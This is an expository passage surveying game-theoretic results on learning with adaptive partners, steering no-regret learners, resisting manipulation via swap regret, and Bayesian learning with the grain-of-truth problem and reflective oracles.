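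The partners in the proof also have no reason to behave as they do. If both players receive the same payoff, a partner who plays at random until the agent leaves also hurts itself. If the agent holds each action for 100 rounds, the partner could earn both of them about 0.99 per round by copying the agent's previous action, but playing at random earns them only 1/N. Loftin and Oliehoek's proof allows this because it lets the partner follow any strategy, regardless of the partner's payoffs.

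Failure may not require such extreme behaviour. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk found in *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games* that one slightly responsive player is enough to make achieving no regret impossible. Their setting is different, but the result is a reason not to attribute failure only to partners with perfect foresight.

### Partners that a computer could run

A partner can try to predict the agent's next switch by simulating the agent further and further ahead until a switch is nearly certain. This simulation ends if the agent always switches eventually, but it may run forever if the agent can decide at random to stop switching permanently, because the probability of a switch may then never get high enough. In its general form, the theorem therefore needs partners that no program can implement. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm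 can guarantee zero adaptive regret with every computable open-ended partner.

An agent that never randomises cannot learn to act well with every open-ended partner. A variation on Ryabko and Hutter's two-action environments shows this. One action always gives a reward of ½, while the other, risky action gives 0 or 1 depending on the partner's move. One partner makes the risky action give 0 forever. Each of the others does the same until some round s. From then on, it makes the risky action give 1 whenever the agent's current run of that action has lasted more rounds than were played before the run began. All these partners are open-ended and easy to program.

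The agent then faces the same dilemma as in the original environments. If the partner never rewards the risky action, each long run of it pulls the agent's average down to ¼ or below, but if the agent stops making such runs, it may miss a partner who would reward them. An agent that randomises can avoid this particular dilemma. It keeps making long runs forever, but at unpredictable times and less and less often, so that the expected loss from them at any given time shrinks to zero. It is an open question whether randomising can work against all computable open-ended partners at once.

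Older results on computation in repeated games are related but don't answer this. Zame and Nachbar (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved that many games with discounting, including the prisoner's dilemma, have computable strategies to which no computable strategy is a best response. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, proved something stronger for average rewards. They compare the agent only with strategies that make the same moves as the agent for some initial number of rounds. Even with this grace period, there is a partner in the prisoner's dilemma that needs only modest computing time and with which no computable agent comes close to the best possible result. The strategies in this comparison include some that no program can follow, whereas the theorem of Loftin and Oliehoek compares the agent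 with constant actions, which any program can follow.

Fortnow and Whang also show that one computable strategy eventually does as well as possible against every partner that is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. But no agent can do this quickly against all of them. For example, a partner might defect until the agent has played a particular sequence of 30 moves, and then cooperate for as long as the agent defects. This partner always gives the agent another chance, and a computer could easily run it, since it needs only 31 states. But there are 2³⁰ possible sequences, so for any agent, some version of this partner will still be defecting after a billion rounds. With the payoffs Fortnow and Whang use, the agent earns at most 1 in each of these rounds, compared with 4 once it has found the sequence.

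The question about computable open-ended partners still appears to be unanswered. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to their knowledge, it was unclear under what conditions an agent can minimise regret when other players react to its deviations. Their own algorithms assume fading memory, which rules out ordinary fictitious play because that method gives the first round as much weight as the latest.

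### Partners who have reasons for adapting

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest that theorists should restrict why a partner adapts rather than how long it remembers. They outline two ways to do this and leave finding algorithms with guarantees for either to future work.

One approach is to assume that the partner has beliefs about the agent's strategy and chooses the simplest machine among the best responses to those beliefs. If the partner in the running example is certain that the agent will always play a1, it plays b1 forever. This rules out the unforgiving partner, because its threat adds complexity without increasing its payoff. If the partner thinks that constant a1 and constant a2 are equally likely, it does better by adapting. Assuming shared payoffs, any constant reply would earn it an average of 1, while learning which action the agent plays and matching it would earn 2 in the long run.

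This assumption doesn't determine what the partner does if the agent plays a2 and later returns to a1. A machine with two states can match either constant agent by starting with b1 and changing to b2 if the agent plays a2. The partner never expected the agent to return to a1, so a machine that then goes back to b1 and one that stays with b2 forever have the same expected payoff, and they also have the same number of states. With the second machine, an agent that tries a2 once makes a1 worthless for the rest of the game. Excluding such a partner would require assuming that it considers it possible for the agent to switch actions.

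The other proposal limits how deeply the partner reasons. In a cognitive hierarchy, level-0 players follow fixed strategies. Level-1 players respond to their beliefs about level-0 players, and each higher level accounts for how the levels below adapt. A partner whose level has an upper limit may still be a complicated learner, but its behaviour has to be a sensible response to something the agent could plausibly do. Fictitious play is a natural choice for someone who believes the other player's strategy is fixed, so a low limit wouldn't exclude partners who need ever longer trials. It might exclude those who wait for the agent to give up.

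*ROTATE* (2025), a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates, uses a restriction with a similar purpose. It trains the agent with teammates chosen to maximize its regret, but admits only teammates with some minimum level of competence. Without this requirement, the search may produce teammates that perform badly with everyone, which makes learning harder and doesn't prepare the agent for any teammate it is likely to meet.

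### Partners who already cooperate with each other

People who work together usually have conventions that let them cooperate with new colleagues. Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, turned this into a definition. A group of players is socially intelligent if it meets two conditions:

- Each member is consistent, which means that its external regret is low whatever the other player does.
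- Any two members are compatible, which means that they do about as well together as in some efficient equilibrium of the one-round game.

In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium is called efficient here if no other equilibrium is better for both players.

Such players are easy to construct. Each one follows an agreed convention and tracks its own regret. If its regret rises above a threshold, it switches permanently to a standard learning algorithm such as multiplicative weights, because the other player is probably not following the convention.

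No agent can cooperate with all of these partners, even though they are rational learners who want to cooperate. Loftin and colleagues explain this with a secret code. Any socially intelligent group remains socially intelligent if its members are changed to open with a particular sequence of moves and to fall back on some arbitrary consistent strategy when the other player doesn't produce the right sequence. With ten actions and a code of five moves, a stranger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing correctly. Cooperating with every socially intelligent partner is therefore as hard as cooperating with every consistent one.

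An outsider could instead study the group before joining in. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) give the outsider records of past games between members, including each player's type, which determines its payoffs. In a new game, the outsider doesn't know its partner's type. The paper measures success by altruistic regret, which is how far the partner's payoff falls short of what the partner would earn in the efficient equilibrium that is worst for it.

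The agent needs both conditions to benefit from these records. If the members are consistent but not compatible, they may all have settled into inefficient habits, and the agent can't learn anything better even from unlimited data. If they are compatible but not consistent, a single wrong move may set off permanent punishment, as with the unforgiving partner, so the agent has to imitate a member perfectly for the whole game.

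With both conditions, it can imitate for a while and then commit:

1. The agent copies the recorded behaviour of members for the first L rounds, which brings play close to an efficient equilibrium.
2. From these rounds, it calculates a mixed strategy to which the partner's best response earns the partner at least as much as it has earned so far.
3. It uses that strategy for the rest of the game. The partner is consistent, so it must learn to respond nearly as well as possible.

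The agent needs to imitate only the opening, but that can still take an enormous amount of data. With K recorded games, N actions and |Θ| types, the part of the regret bound that comes from imperfect imitation is

N^(2(L+1)) · |Θ| · L² · ln K / K,

or L, if that is smaller. With two actions and two types, reducing it to 0.1 takes about 36 million recorded games for L = 5 and 220 billion for L = 10. Imitating a whole game of 100 rounds would take about 10⁶⁸. L can't be very small either, because the average over the first L rounds must already be close to an efficient equilibrium, and any rounds that members spend on identifying each other count towards that average.

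Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. If members recognise each other by a handshake of three rounds with ten actions, there are a million possible openings. If all are equally likely, the agent must have seen about 900,000 of them to keep its risk of failing below 10%. After a failed handshake, the partner may never reveal its type, and the agent's altruistic regret can reach its maximum.

The definition of successful cooperation is also weak. Mutual defection counts as efficient under it in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, because it is the only equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate in every round are not even consistent, because their external regret grows each round.

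Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, apply the same model and bound to AI assistants. They imagine a team leader who uses an assistant to allocate work. The assistant repeatedly ignores constraints that colleagues have mentioned, so the colleagues stop mentioning them. This rarely happens in the conversations between people that the assistant was trained on, so it hasn't learned to ask about them. A small difference from how a human assistant would behave has led users to behave in a way that is absent from the training data. Çelikok and colleagues conclude that imitating people may be the wrong training objective for long-term cooperation, since an assistant that can rely on its users to adapt sensibly needs to imitate people only until it has learned what a particular user wants.

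## Steering an opponent whose learning rule is known

The agents in the last section did not know how their partners adapt, and lost to them. Other opponents are far more predictable. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives the example of marketplaces such as Airbnb, eBay and Google Ads, where sellers use algorithms to make decisions. An agent that knows such an algorithm can work out how each of its moves will change the opponent's later responses, and plan accordingly. Researchers call this agent the optimiser and its opponent the learner. The learner is usually no-regret, which means its external regret is sublinear whatever the optimiser does.

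### What the optimiser can earn by committing

The optimiser's simplest plan is to play the same mix of actions in every round. A no-regret learner must then respond about as well as it can in almost every round, because worse responses would add to its regret. The Stackelberg value is the most the optimiser can earn per round by committing to one mix when the learner best-responds to it. If several responses are equally good for the learner, the definition assumes it picks the one the optimiser prefers.

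Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study the following game in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*. Each cell gives the optimiser's payoff and then the learner's, and ε is a small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the optimiser plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimiser gets −2. If it plays Bottom at most half the time, the optimiser averages at most 0 whatever the learner does. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0. The optimiser can get this by always playing Top, to which the learner responds with Left, or by playing Top and Bottom equally often, provided the learner responds with Right.

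An even mix is risky because Mid and Right then give the learner the same payoff, and the optimiser loses 2 whenever the learner plays Mid. Playing Top 51% of the time avoids the tie. Right then earns the learner 0.02 more per round than Mid, and the optimiser earns −0.04 when the learner plays Right. If the learner's regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000, it can play Mid in at most 50,000 of them. In a longer game, the maximum share of rounds in which the learner plays Mid shrinks, and the optimiser can play Top closer to half the time.

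Deng and colleagues use such margins to prove that, against any no-regret learner, the optimiser can get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value per round if the game is long enough. They assume that the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats. The optimiser needs to know the learner's payoffs but not its algorithm.

### How steering can earn more

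Many standard algorithms track the total that each action would have earned against all of the optimiser's moves so far. An algorithm is γ-mean-based if it plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total is more than γT behind another's, where T is the number of rounds. It is mean-based if γ goes to zero as T grows. EXP3 and multiplicative weights have mean-based versions. Fictitious play is the extreme case because it always plays the action with the highest total.

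Suppose that ε = 0.1 and the game lasts 1,000 rounds. The optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The table shows the totals of a learner that always plays the leading action:

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **500** | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| **550** | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| **750** | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right |
| **1,000** | −450 | 0 | 0 | – |

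During the first half, Left builds a small lead and Mid falls far behind. The optimiser earns nothing in these rounds, apart from a possible loss in the first one, when all totals are tied. When the optimiser switches to Bottom, the learner's best response is Mid, but Mid's total at that point is −500. Left loses its lead after 50 rounds, and the learner moves to Right. Mid takes another 450 rounds to catch up, and the optimiser earns 2 in each. Its total is 900, or 0.9 per round, whereas no commitment could have earned it more than 0.

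In general, the plan earns 1 − ε per round. Deng and colleagues let ε shrink as the game gets longer, but more slowly than γ, so the average payoff approaches 1 against any mean-based learner. If the learner randomises, the optimiser loses some payoff each time the leading action changes. For ε = 0.1, the plan earns about 0.88 per round over a million rounds against multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.001.

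The optimiser cannot average much more than 1 per round in this game. It gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, which earns it 2. The learner plays Right only while Mid's total is at most about 0, which requires the optimiser to play Top at least as often as Bottom. The optimiser can therefore earn 2 in at most about half of all rounds.

The learner's external regret in the 1,000-round example is zero. It earned 50 from Left in the first half, lost 50 in the next 50 rounds, and earned nothing from Right, for a total of 0. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0.

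### When steering gains nothing

The learner made a mistake that does not show up in a comparison with constant actions. In the 450 rounds in which it played Right, the optimiser always played Bottom, and Mid would have earned 1 every time. Swap regret, which includes such mistakes, is the most the learner could have gained by applying a fixed replacement rule to its own actions, such as "play Mid wherever I played Right", if the optimiser's moves had stayed the same. Here it is 450. A no-swap-regret learner keeps its swap regret sublinear whatever the optimiser does.

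Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser facing a no-swap-regret learner can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round, up to a vanishing amount. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Let α be the mix of the optimiser's actions in the rounds where the learner played b. If some other action were clearly better against α, the learner could have gained by replacing b with it, so this can happen only in groups that contain a vanishing share of all rounds. In every other group, b is a best response to α, so the optimiser could have earned the same average by committing to α, and that average is at most the Stackelberg value.

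An agent also gains nothing by steering a learner that has only two actions, because every no-regret learner is then a no-swap-regret learner. A replacement rule can turn every b₁ into b₂, turn every b₂ into b₁, or do both. The gain from either single replacement is the gain from always playing one action, and the gain from doing both is the sum of those two gains. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent cannot steer a no-regret learner into cooperating.

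In a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number, a no-regret learner earns almost as much as its best response to the optimiser's average mix would earn. The optimiser gets the rest, which is at most the Stackelberg value.

### Steering as control of the running totals

Planning against a known rule requires a summary of the past, as discussed at the start. For a mean-based learner, the running totals are nearly sufficient, and only the differences between them matter. A learner with N actions therefore has a state of N − 1 numbers. In the game above, let x be Left's lead over Right and y be Mid's lead over Right. Both start at 0, and each round changes them as follows:

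- Top adds ε to x and subtracts 1 from y.
- Bottom subtracts 1 from x and adds 1 to y.

The learner plays Right where x and y are both negative. The optimiser wants to play Bottom in this region for as long as possible, but each round of Bottom moves the state closer to the region where the learner plays Mid. The plan above first takes the state far down to x = 50 and y = −500, and the optimiser then earns its reward on the way back up.

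Deng and colleagues turn this into a general control problem. A plan lists the mixes the optimiser will use, in order, and how long it uses each, as a share of the game. The plan traces a path through the space of totals, and the optimiser's reward depends on which action has the highest total along each part of the path. Let U be the highest average reward any path can give. The optimiser can guarantee nearly U per round against every mean-based learner, without knowing which mean-based algorithm its opponent uses. No plan fixed in advance can guarantee more against all of them.

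Two observations simplify the search. If the optimiser uses several mixes in a row while the same action leads, it can replace them with their average and get the same reward, so it only has to change its mix when the leading action changes. Doubling the length of every part of a path also doubles the reward, so the problem is the same at every scale. Deng and colleagues conjecture that the best plan either has at most N steps or repeats a loop of at most N steps, possibly on a growing scale. They leave open how to find it.

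### The cost of computing the best plan

When the optimiser has two actions, the totals after any round depend only on how often it has played Top. If the learner responds only to these totals, a computer can solve a 1,000-round game by working backwards through about 500,000 combinations of round and count. This is practical only for small games, because with 20 actions there are about 10⁴⁰ possible combinations of counts after the last round alone.

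Three papers have made it look increasingly unlikely that a shortcut exists. All three assume that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time cannot be solved in polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, first studied an opponent that uses fictitious play. They used the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return to its start. In the games they built, the optimiser can earn either T in total or at most T − 1, depending on whether such a route exists, so finding the best plan would solve the routing problem. But losing one point over a whole game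 hardly matters, and fictitious play is not a no-regret algorithm.

A year later, *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) removed both limitations. It proves that no polynomial-time planner facing a multiplicative-weights learner can always get within cT of the best total, for some constant c > 0. The proof relies on a version of the travelling salesman problem in which any two cities are either 1 or 2 apart, and even finding a tour within 0.18% of the shortest is hard. The construction turns that relative gap into a loss in every round. The result holds even if the learner changes its probabilities very slowly, with a learning rate as low as 1/T^0.99.

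Their planner had to choose a single action in each round, but mixing often makes planning easier. For example, the Stackelberg value is easy to compute because the optimiser may mix. For each of the learner's actions, a linear program finds the best mix that makes that action a best response. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that mixing does not make steering easier. The theorem covers every deterministic learning rule that is mean-based with a small enough γ, even if the planner is designed for that rule.

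### Why the best plan can hide a hard problem

The proof by Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis uses a game built from a graph, a set of points (vertices) of which some pairs are neighbours. Suppose there are ten vertices. The optimiser can activate or harvest each vertex, and it also has a setup action. The learner has one rewarding action per vertex, a neutral action whose total is always 0, and several alarm actions. The optimiser earns 1 when it harvests a vertex while the learner plays the rewarding action for that vertex, and nothing otherwise. A good plan then works as follows:

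1. The optimiser plays the setup action for 1,000 rounds. This brings the total of every rewarding action to −100 and that of every alarm to −150.
2. It activates one vertex for 150 rounds. The rewarding action for this vertex rises to 50 and takes the lead, while the alarms connected with the vertex rise to 0.
3. It harvests the vertex for 50 rounds and earns about 1 in each. Every harvest lowers the rewarding action's total by 1, so it ends at 0.
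4. It moves on to another vertex.

The plan fails if the new vertex is a neighbour of one that the optimiser activated before. Each pair of neighbours has its own alarm, which adds up the activations of both. After the second activation, this alarm stands at 150 and the rewarding action at 50, so the learner plays the alarm and the optimiser gets nothing. To earn a lot, the optimiser must find a large independent set, which is a set of vertices in which no two are neighbours, and this problem is known to be hard.

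The main step of the proof shows that the optimiser can't avoid the difficulty by mixing so as to activate many vertices a little at a time. A vertex can bring in substantial reward only while its activation count is close to the setup level and each neighbour's count is at most about half of that. The optimiser's counts therefore determine an independent set whose size limits the reward.

The proof relies on the fact that, for some constant r, it is NP-hard to tell graphs whose largest independent set contains 1/r of all vertices from graphs whose largest independent set contains at most 1/(128r) of them. The optimiser can earn about 1/(6r) per round in the first kind of graph, but at most about 1/(21r) in the second. A planner that always came within 1/(24r) of the best average payoff could therefore tell the two kinds apart.

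This leaves considerable room for steering in practice. Since r is at least 2, the theorem's unavoidable loss may be no more than about 0.02 per round, and possibly much less. The games are worst cases with exact payoffs, and their size grows with the horizon. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether the difficulty survives small random changes to the payoffs. An optimiser can also exploit a learner without finding the best plan, as the game with Top and Bottom shows.

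Efficient plans exist for several kinds of games. In repeated auctions, for example, a seller can extract nearly the full value of the goods from a mean-based buyer. *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* (Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2024) covers cases where the optimiser's reward depends almost entirely on what the learner does, so the optimiser only has to bring the learner to a desired strategy.

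### Why zero-sum games stay easy

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the value of the game is what the optimiser can guarantee per round against any opponent. An optimiser that can predict the learner's current probabilities earns at least this value in every round by playing the best single action against them. Over T rounds, no plan can earn more than T times the value plus the learner's regret bound. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis conclude that this short-sighted rule falls short of the best plan by at most the learner's regret, which is negligible per round in a long game.

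More elaborate planning also adds little. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis show that against a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, the best plan is to play one fixed mix throughout. In total, this earns at most ln(m)/η more than the value of the game, where m is the number of the learner's actions and η its learning rate. The optimiser earns the extra reward while the learner is still giving up its bad actions. When play is in discrete rounds, the optimiser can earn at most another ηT/2 over T rounds, because the learner always reacts one round late. With three actions, a million rounds and η = 0.001, the two bounds add up to about 1,600, or 0.0016 per round.

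### When the optimiser doesn't know the learner's payoffs

All of these plans depend on the learner's payoffs, which a real opponent may keep private. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) showed that an optimiser cannot guarantee itself the Stackelberg value if it knows only that the learner is no-regret. They constructed two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For every algorithm the optimiser might use, some no-regret learner makes it fall short by a constant amount per round in one of the two games. The optimiser could do well in either game if it knew which one it was playing, but such a learner's behaviour doesn't reveal enough about its payoffs.

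The optimiser can succeed if it knows more about how the learner updates. Zhang and colleagues give two examples:

- A learner with two actions always shifts probability towards whichever would have been better in the last round. The direction of the shift shows the optimiser which action is the better response to its current mix. With two actions of its own, it can find the mix at which the learner's preference changes by repeatedly halving the range, so 20 tests locate this point to within a millionth.
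- A learner updates its probabilities by a known formula with known step sizes, perhaps with some random noise. The optimiser plays each of its actions many times and calculates from the learner's changing probabilities how its payoffs compare.

In both cases the optimiser then commits to a mix, with a safety margin for errors in its estimates. As with the 51% mix above, a wider margin lowers the optimiser's payoff in every round, while a narrower one reduces the learner's loss from each mistake, so the learner can make more mistakes for the same regret. If the learner's regret is at most f(T) and the optimiser has estimated the payoffs precisely enough, the best margin leaves a total shortfall of order √(T · f(T)), and no method can improve on this rate. For a learner with regret of order √T, the shortfall is of order T^(3/4).

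A learner that is easy to exploit can be hard to learn about. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite a result by Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli for games in which the optimiser has to discover the best commitment by playing. The number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially against no-swap-regret learners but can grow exponentially against mean-based learners, because the long memory that makes mean-based learners exploitable also slows their reaction to each test.

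### Learners that resist exploitation

A learner can protect itself by keeping its swap regret low. Blum and Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one by running a separate copy of it for each action. In the game with Top and Bottom, the copy responsible for Right would learn only from rounds in which Bottom was played. It would soon move to Mid, and the optimiser's income would turn into a loss.

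This protection takes time to become effective. With N actions, the standard bound on external regret grows like √(T log N), while the bound on swap regret for this method grows like √(T · N log N), so the learner needs N times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret.

Only low swap regret fully protects a learner against an optimiser. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that if an algorithm can incur a swap regret of R over T rounds, there is a game in which an optimiser earns R/2 more in total than T times the Stackelberg value. The paper's construction gives the optimiser 2^N actions, so a learner with a large swap regret is not necessarily exploitable in the game it is playing.

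The learner may also have private information, such as how much a buyer values the item on sale that day. Mansour and colleagues give an example in which an optimiser can exploit such a learner in every round, even if it runs a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each possible valuation. They propose a stronger measure, polytope swap regret, which treats the learner's whole plan, with a response for every valuation, as one action. Keeping it low prevents exploitation, but their algorithm becomes slow when there are many possible valuations. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) develops a related measure, profile swap regret, for a wider class of games. It proves that a learner which keeps this measure low can't be manipulated, and that every learner which doesn't will do strictly worse with some optimiser.

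### Which learning algorithm is best?

Both players can earn more when the learner can be steered than when it resists. In a variant of the game above, the learner earns 1 more whenever the optimiser plays Bottom, whatever the learner does, and the optimiser earns 0.01 instead of 0 when Top meets Left. The learner's extra payoff doesn't affect the differences between its totals, so the optimiser can steer a mean-based learner exactly as before. With ε = 0.1, the optimiser earns about 0.9 per round and the learner earns 0.5. If the learner has no swap regret, the optimiser does best by playing Top throughout, which earns it 0.01 per round and the learner 0.1.

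*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) considers a learner that knows its own payoffs but not the optimiser's, and must choose an algorithm before play begins. One algorithm dominates another if, in the long run, it earns the learner at least as much with every possible optimiser and clearly more with at least one. The paper looks for Pareto-optimal algorithms, which no other algorithm dominates, rather than a single best one.

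Learning algorithms can be compared by their menus. An algorithm's menu is the set of all average outcomes that an optimiser can bring about against it in the long run. An average outcome lists how often each pair of actions occurs over the whole game, which is enough to calculate what both players earn. For ε = 0.1, a mean-based learner's menu includes the outcome with Top and Left in 50% of rounds, Bottom and Left in 5%, and Bottom and Right in 45%, but a no-swap-regret learner's menu does not.

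All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu of outcomes, so in the long run it makes no difference to an optimiser which of them it faces. Every other no-regret algorithm offers at least these outcomes. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that no-swap-regret algorithms are Pareto-optimal, and that in some games other algorithms dominate multiplicative weights. They also find infinitely many other Pareto-optimal menus, which add outcomes to the no-swap-regret menu, but none that would be among the worst for the learner. A learner with a guess about the optimiser's goals could add outcomes that would suit them both if the guess is right, and still have no external regret if it is wrong.

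### Several learners at once

The results for a single learner don't carry over directly to several. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The optimiser has only one action. It loses 1 if the first learner plays B and the second plays A, gains 1 in the reverse case, and gets 0 if they match. In every equilibrium between the learners, the optimiser gets 0 on average. But the learners can cycle through AA, BB and BA forever without regret, even when regret is measured against replacing every play of one action with the other, and the optimiser then loses an average of 1/3 per round.

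Over the whole cycle, the learners' moves are correlated in a way that an ordinary equilibrium doesn't allow. D'Andrea therefore uses correlated equilibria, which are joint patterns of play in which no learner would gain by replacing any of its actions with another. If the learners have no regret for such replacements, the optimiser can guarantee roughly what its best commitment would earn if the learners played the correlated equilibrium worst for the optimiser. That payoff is −1/3 in the example.

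It is also harder for several learners to protect themselves than for one. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) imagine sellers who use pricing algorithms in a marketplace whose owner sets the rules and has much more data than they do. The sellers want the owner to gain nothing by varying its strategy over time. A no-swap-regret algorithm achieves this for a single seller, but if several sellers each run one independently, the owner may still gain by steering them. The sellers could act as one learner if they shared private random numbers, but competitors may not trust each other enough to do so, and regulations often limit what they may share.

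Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the sellers without shared randomness. Each seller has no swap regret, and together the sellers ensure that the owner gains nothing in the long run by changing its strategy. They don't need to know the owner's payoffs, but they must all follow the scheme. They must also compute an ordinary Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game in every round, and no efficient method is known for this in general. Collina and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable, because any efficient algorithms that gave the sellers both joint protection and low external regret could also be used to compute Nash equilibria efficiently.

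## Two agents that each model the other

An optimiser can steer a learner whose rule it knows because the learner doesn't try to steer back. When both agents are equally capable planners, each one's best strategy depends on what it expects the other to do, so each must also predict what the other expects of it. Most of the theory of this case concerns Bayesian players.

### Playing against a prior over partners

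A Bayesian player starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each strategy its partner might use. After every round, it gives more weight to the strategies that predicted the partner's move well. It plays Bayes-optimally if it maximises expected discounted reward under these beliefs, taking into account what it will learn in later rounds.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 1 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and believes that its partner either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. The partner's first move will show which. If the agent opens with cooperation and then adapts, its discounted total is 6 against tit-for-tat and 1.8 against the defector. If it opens with defection, the totals are 5.86 and 2, because tit-for-tat retaliates once before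 cooperation can begin. Opening with cooperation is therefore better if the probability of tit-for-tat is above 59%.

Suppose the partner reasons the same way. If both players start at 70%, both cooperate in the first round, conclude that the other plays tit-for-tat, and earn 0.6 per round from then on. If both start at 50%, both defect in the first round, conclude that the other always defects, and earn 0.2 per round forever. Either way, they soon predict each other perfectly and play as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone.

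Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved a general version of this for infinitely repeated games. Each player must know its own payoffs, see all moves, play Bayes-optimally, and hold beliefs that contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they assign some positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy. Under these conditions, the players eventually predict the course of the game accurately, and their play comes arbitrarily close to that of a Nash equilibrium. They don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that the other is rational.

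The proof relies on how quickly Bayesian predictions improve. If the prior gives the true strategy weight w, the total prediction error over the game is at most proportional to ln(1/w). Reducing the weight from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the bound. Once both players predict well, each chooses a nearly best response to what the other will actually do.

Their predictions may still be wrong about events that never happen. Two players may cooperate forever because each believes the other would punish any defection, even if neither would. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that their moves look like those of an equilibrium, in this case one where both players would punish a defection.

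### Why the prior is hard to construct

In the example, a player that starts at 50% opens with defection but would switch to cooperation if its partner opened with cooperation. This strategy is neither tit-for-tat nor constant defection, the only two strategies that its equally capable partner considers possible. The omission does no harm in the example, because two such players behave exactly like constant defectors. In general, it could prevent each player from learning to predict the other.

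Adding the missing strategy to the list may lead to an endless series of further additions, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Adding player 1's strategy to player 2's list changes player 2's beliefs, and so possibly its best strategy. The new strategy may be missing from player 1's list, and adding it there may change player 1's best strategy in turn. To avoid this, the players need a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. Finding a large set of this kind is the grain-of-truth problem.

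*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some round t, or until its partner defects, and then defects forever. The set also includes a strategy that cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever, with no fixed round t. Whatever a player's prior over this set, its Bayes-optimal strategy is also in the set. Adding tit-for-tat breaks this property. A player that has defected might then want to cooperate in response to a defection, to see whether its partner will return to cooperation. No strategy in the enlarged set does that.

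The economist John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that several reasonable requirements for such a set conflict. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise them as follows:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The set still contains a strategy after a simple modification, such as swapping the names of two actions.
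- For every strategy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

No set meets all four in games like matching pennies. In that game, two players each show one side of a coin, and player 1 wins if the sides match while player 2 wins if they differ. If player 1's moves were predictable, player 2 would win every round, and player 1 would have a reason to change. Both players can predict each other and have no reason to change only if both choose at random, but a Bayesian player has no reason to randomise unless its two actions seem exactly equally good.

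Foster and Young (2001), in *Impossibility of predicting*, showed that in some very simple games where players are uncertain about each other's payoffs, rational players almost never learn to predict each other even approximately, and almost never come close to an equilibrium. In matching pennies, for instance, after a small random change to the payoffs, an exact tie between a player's two actions has probability zero. Each player then has a single best action in every round, which an opponent who had learned to predict it could exploit.

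### Reflective oracles

Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation never finish, because the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Leike and colleagues avoid this with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that any program can query to check whether another program, which may also query the oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

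This exception prevents contradictions. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. No definite answer could be correct. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the exception allows the random answer.

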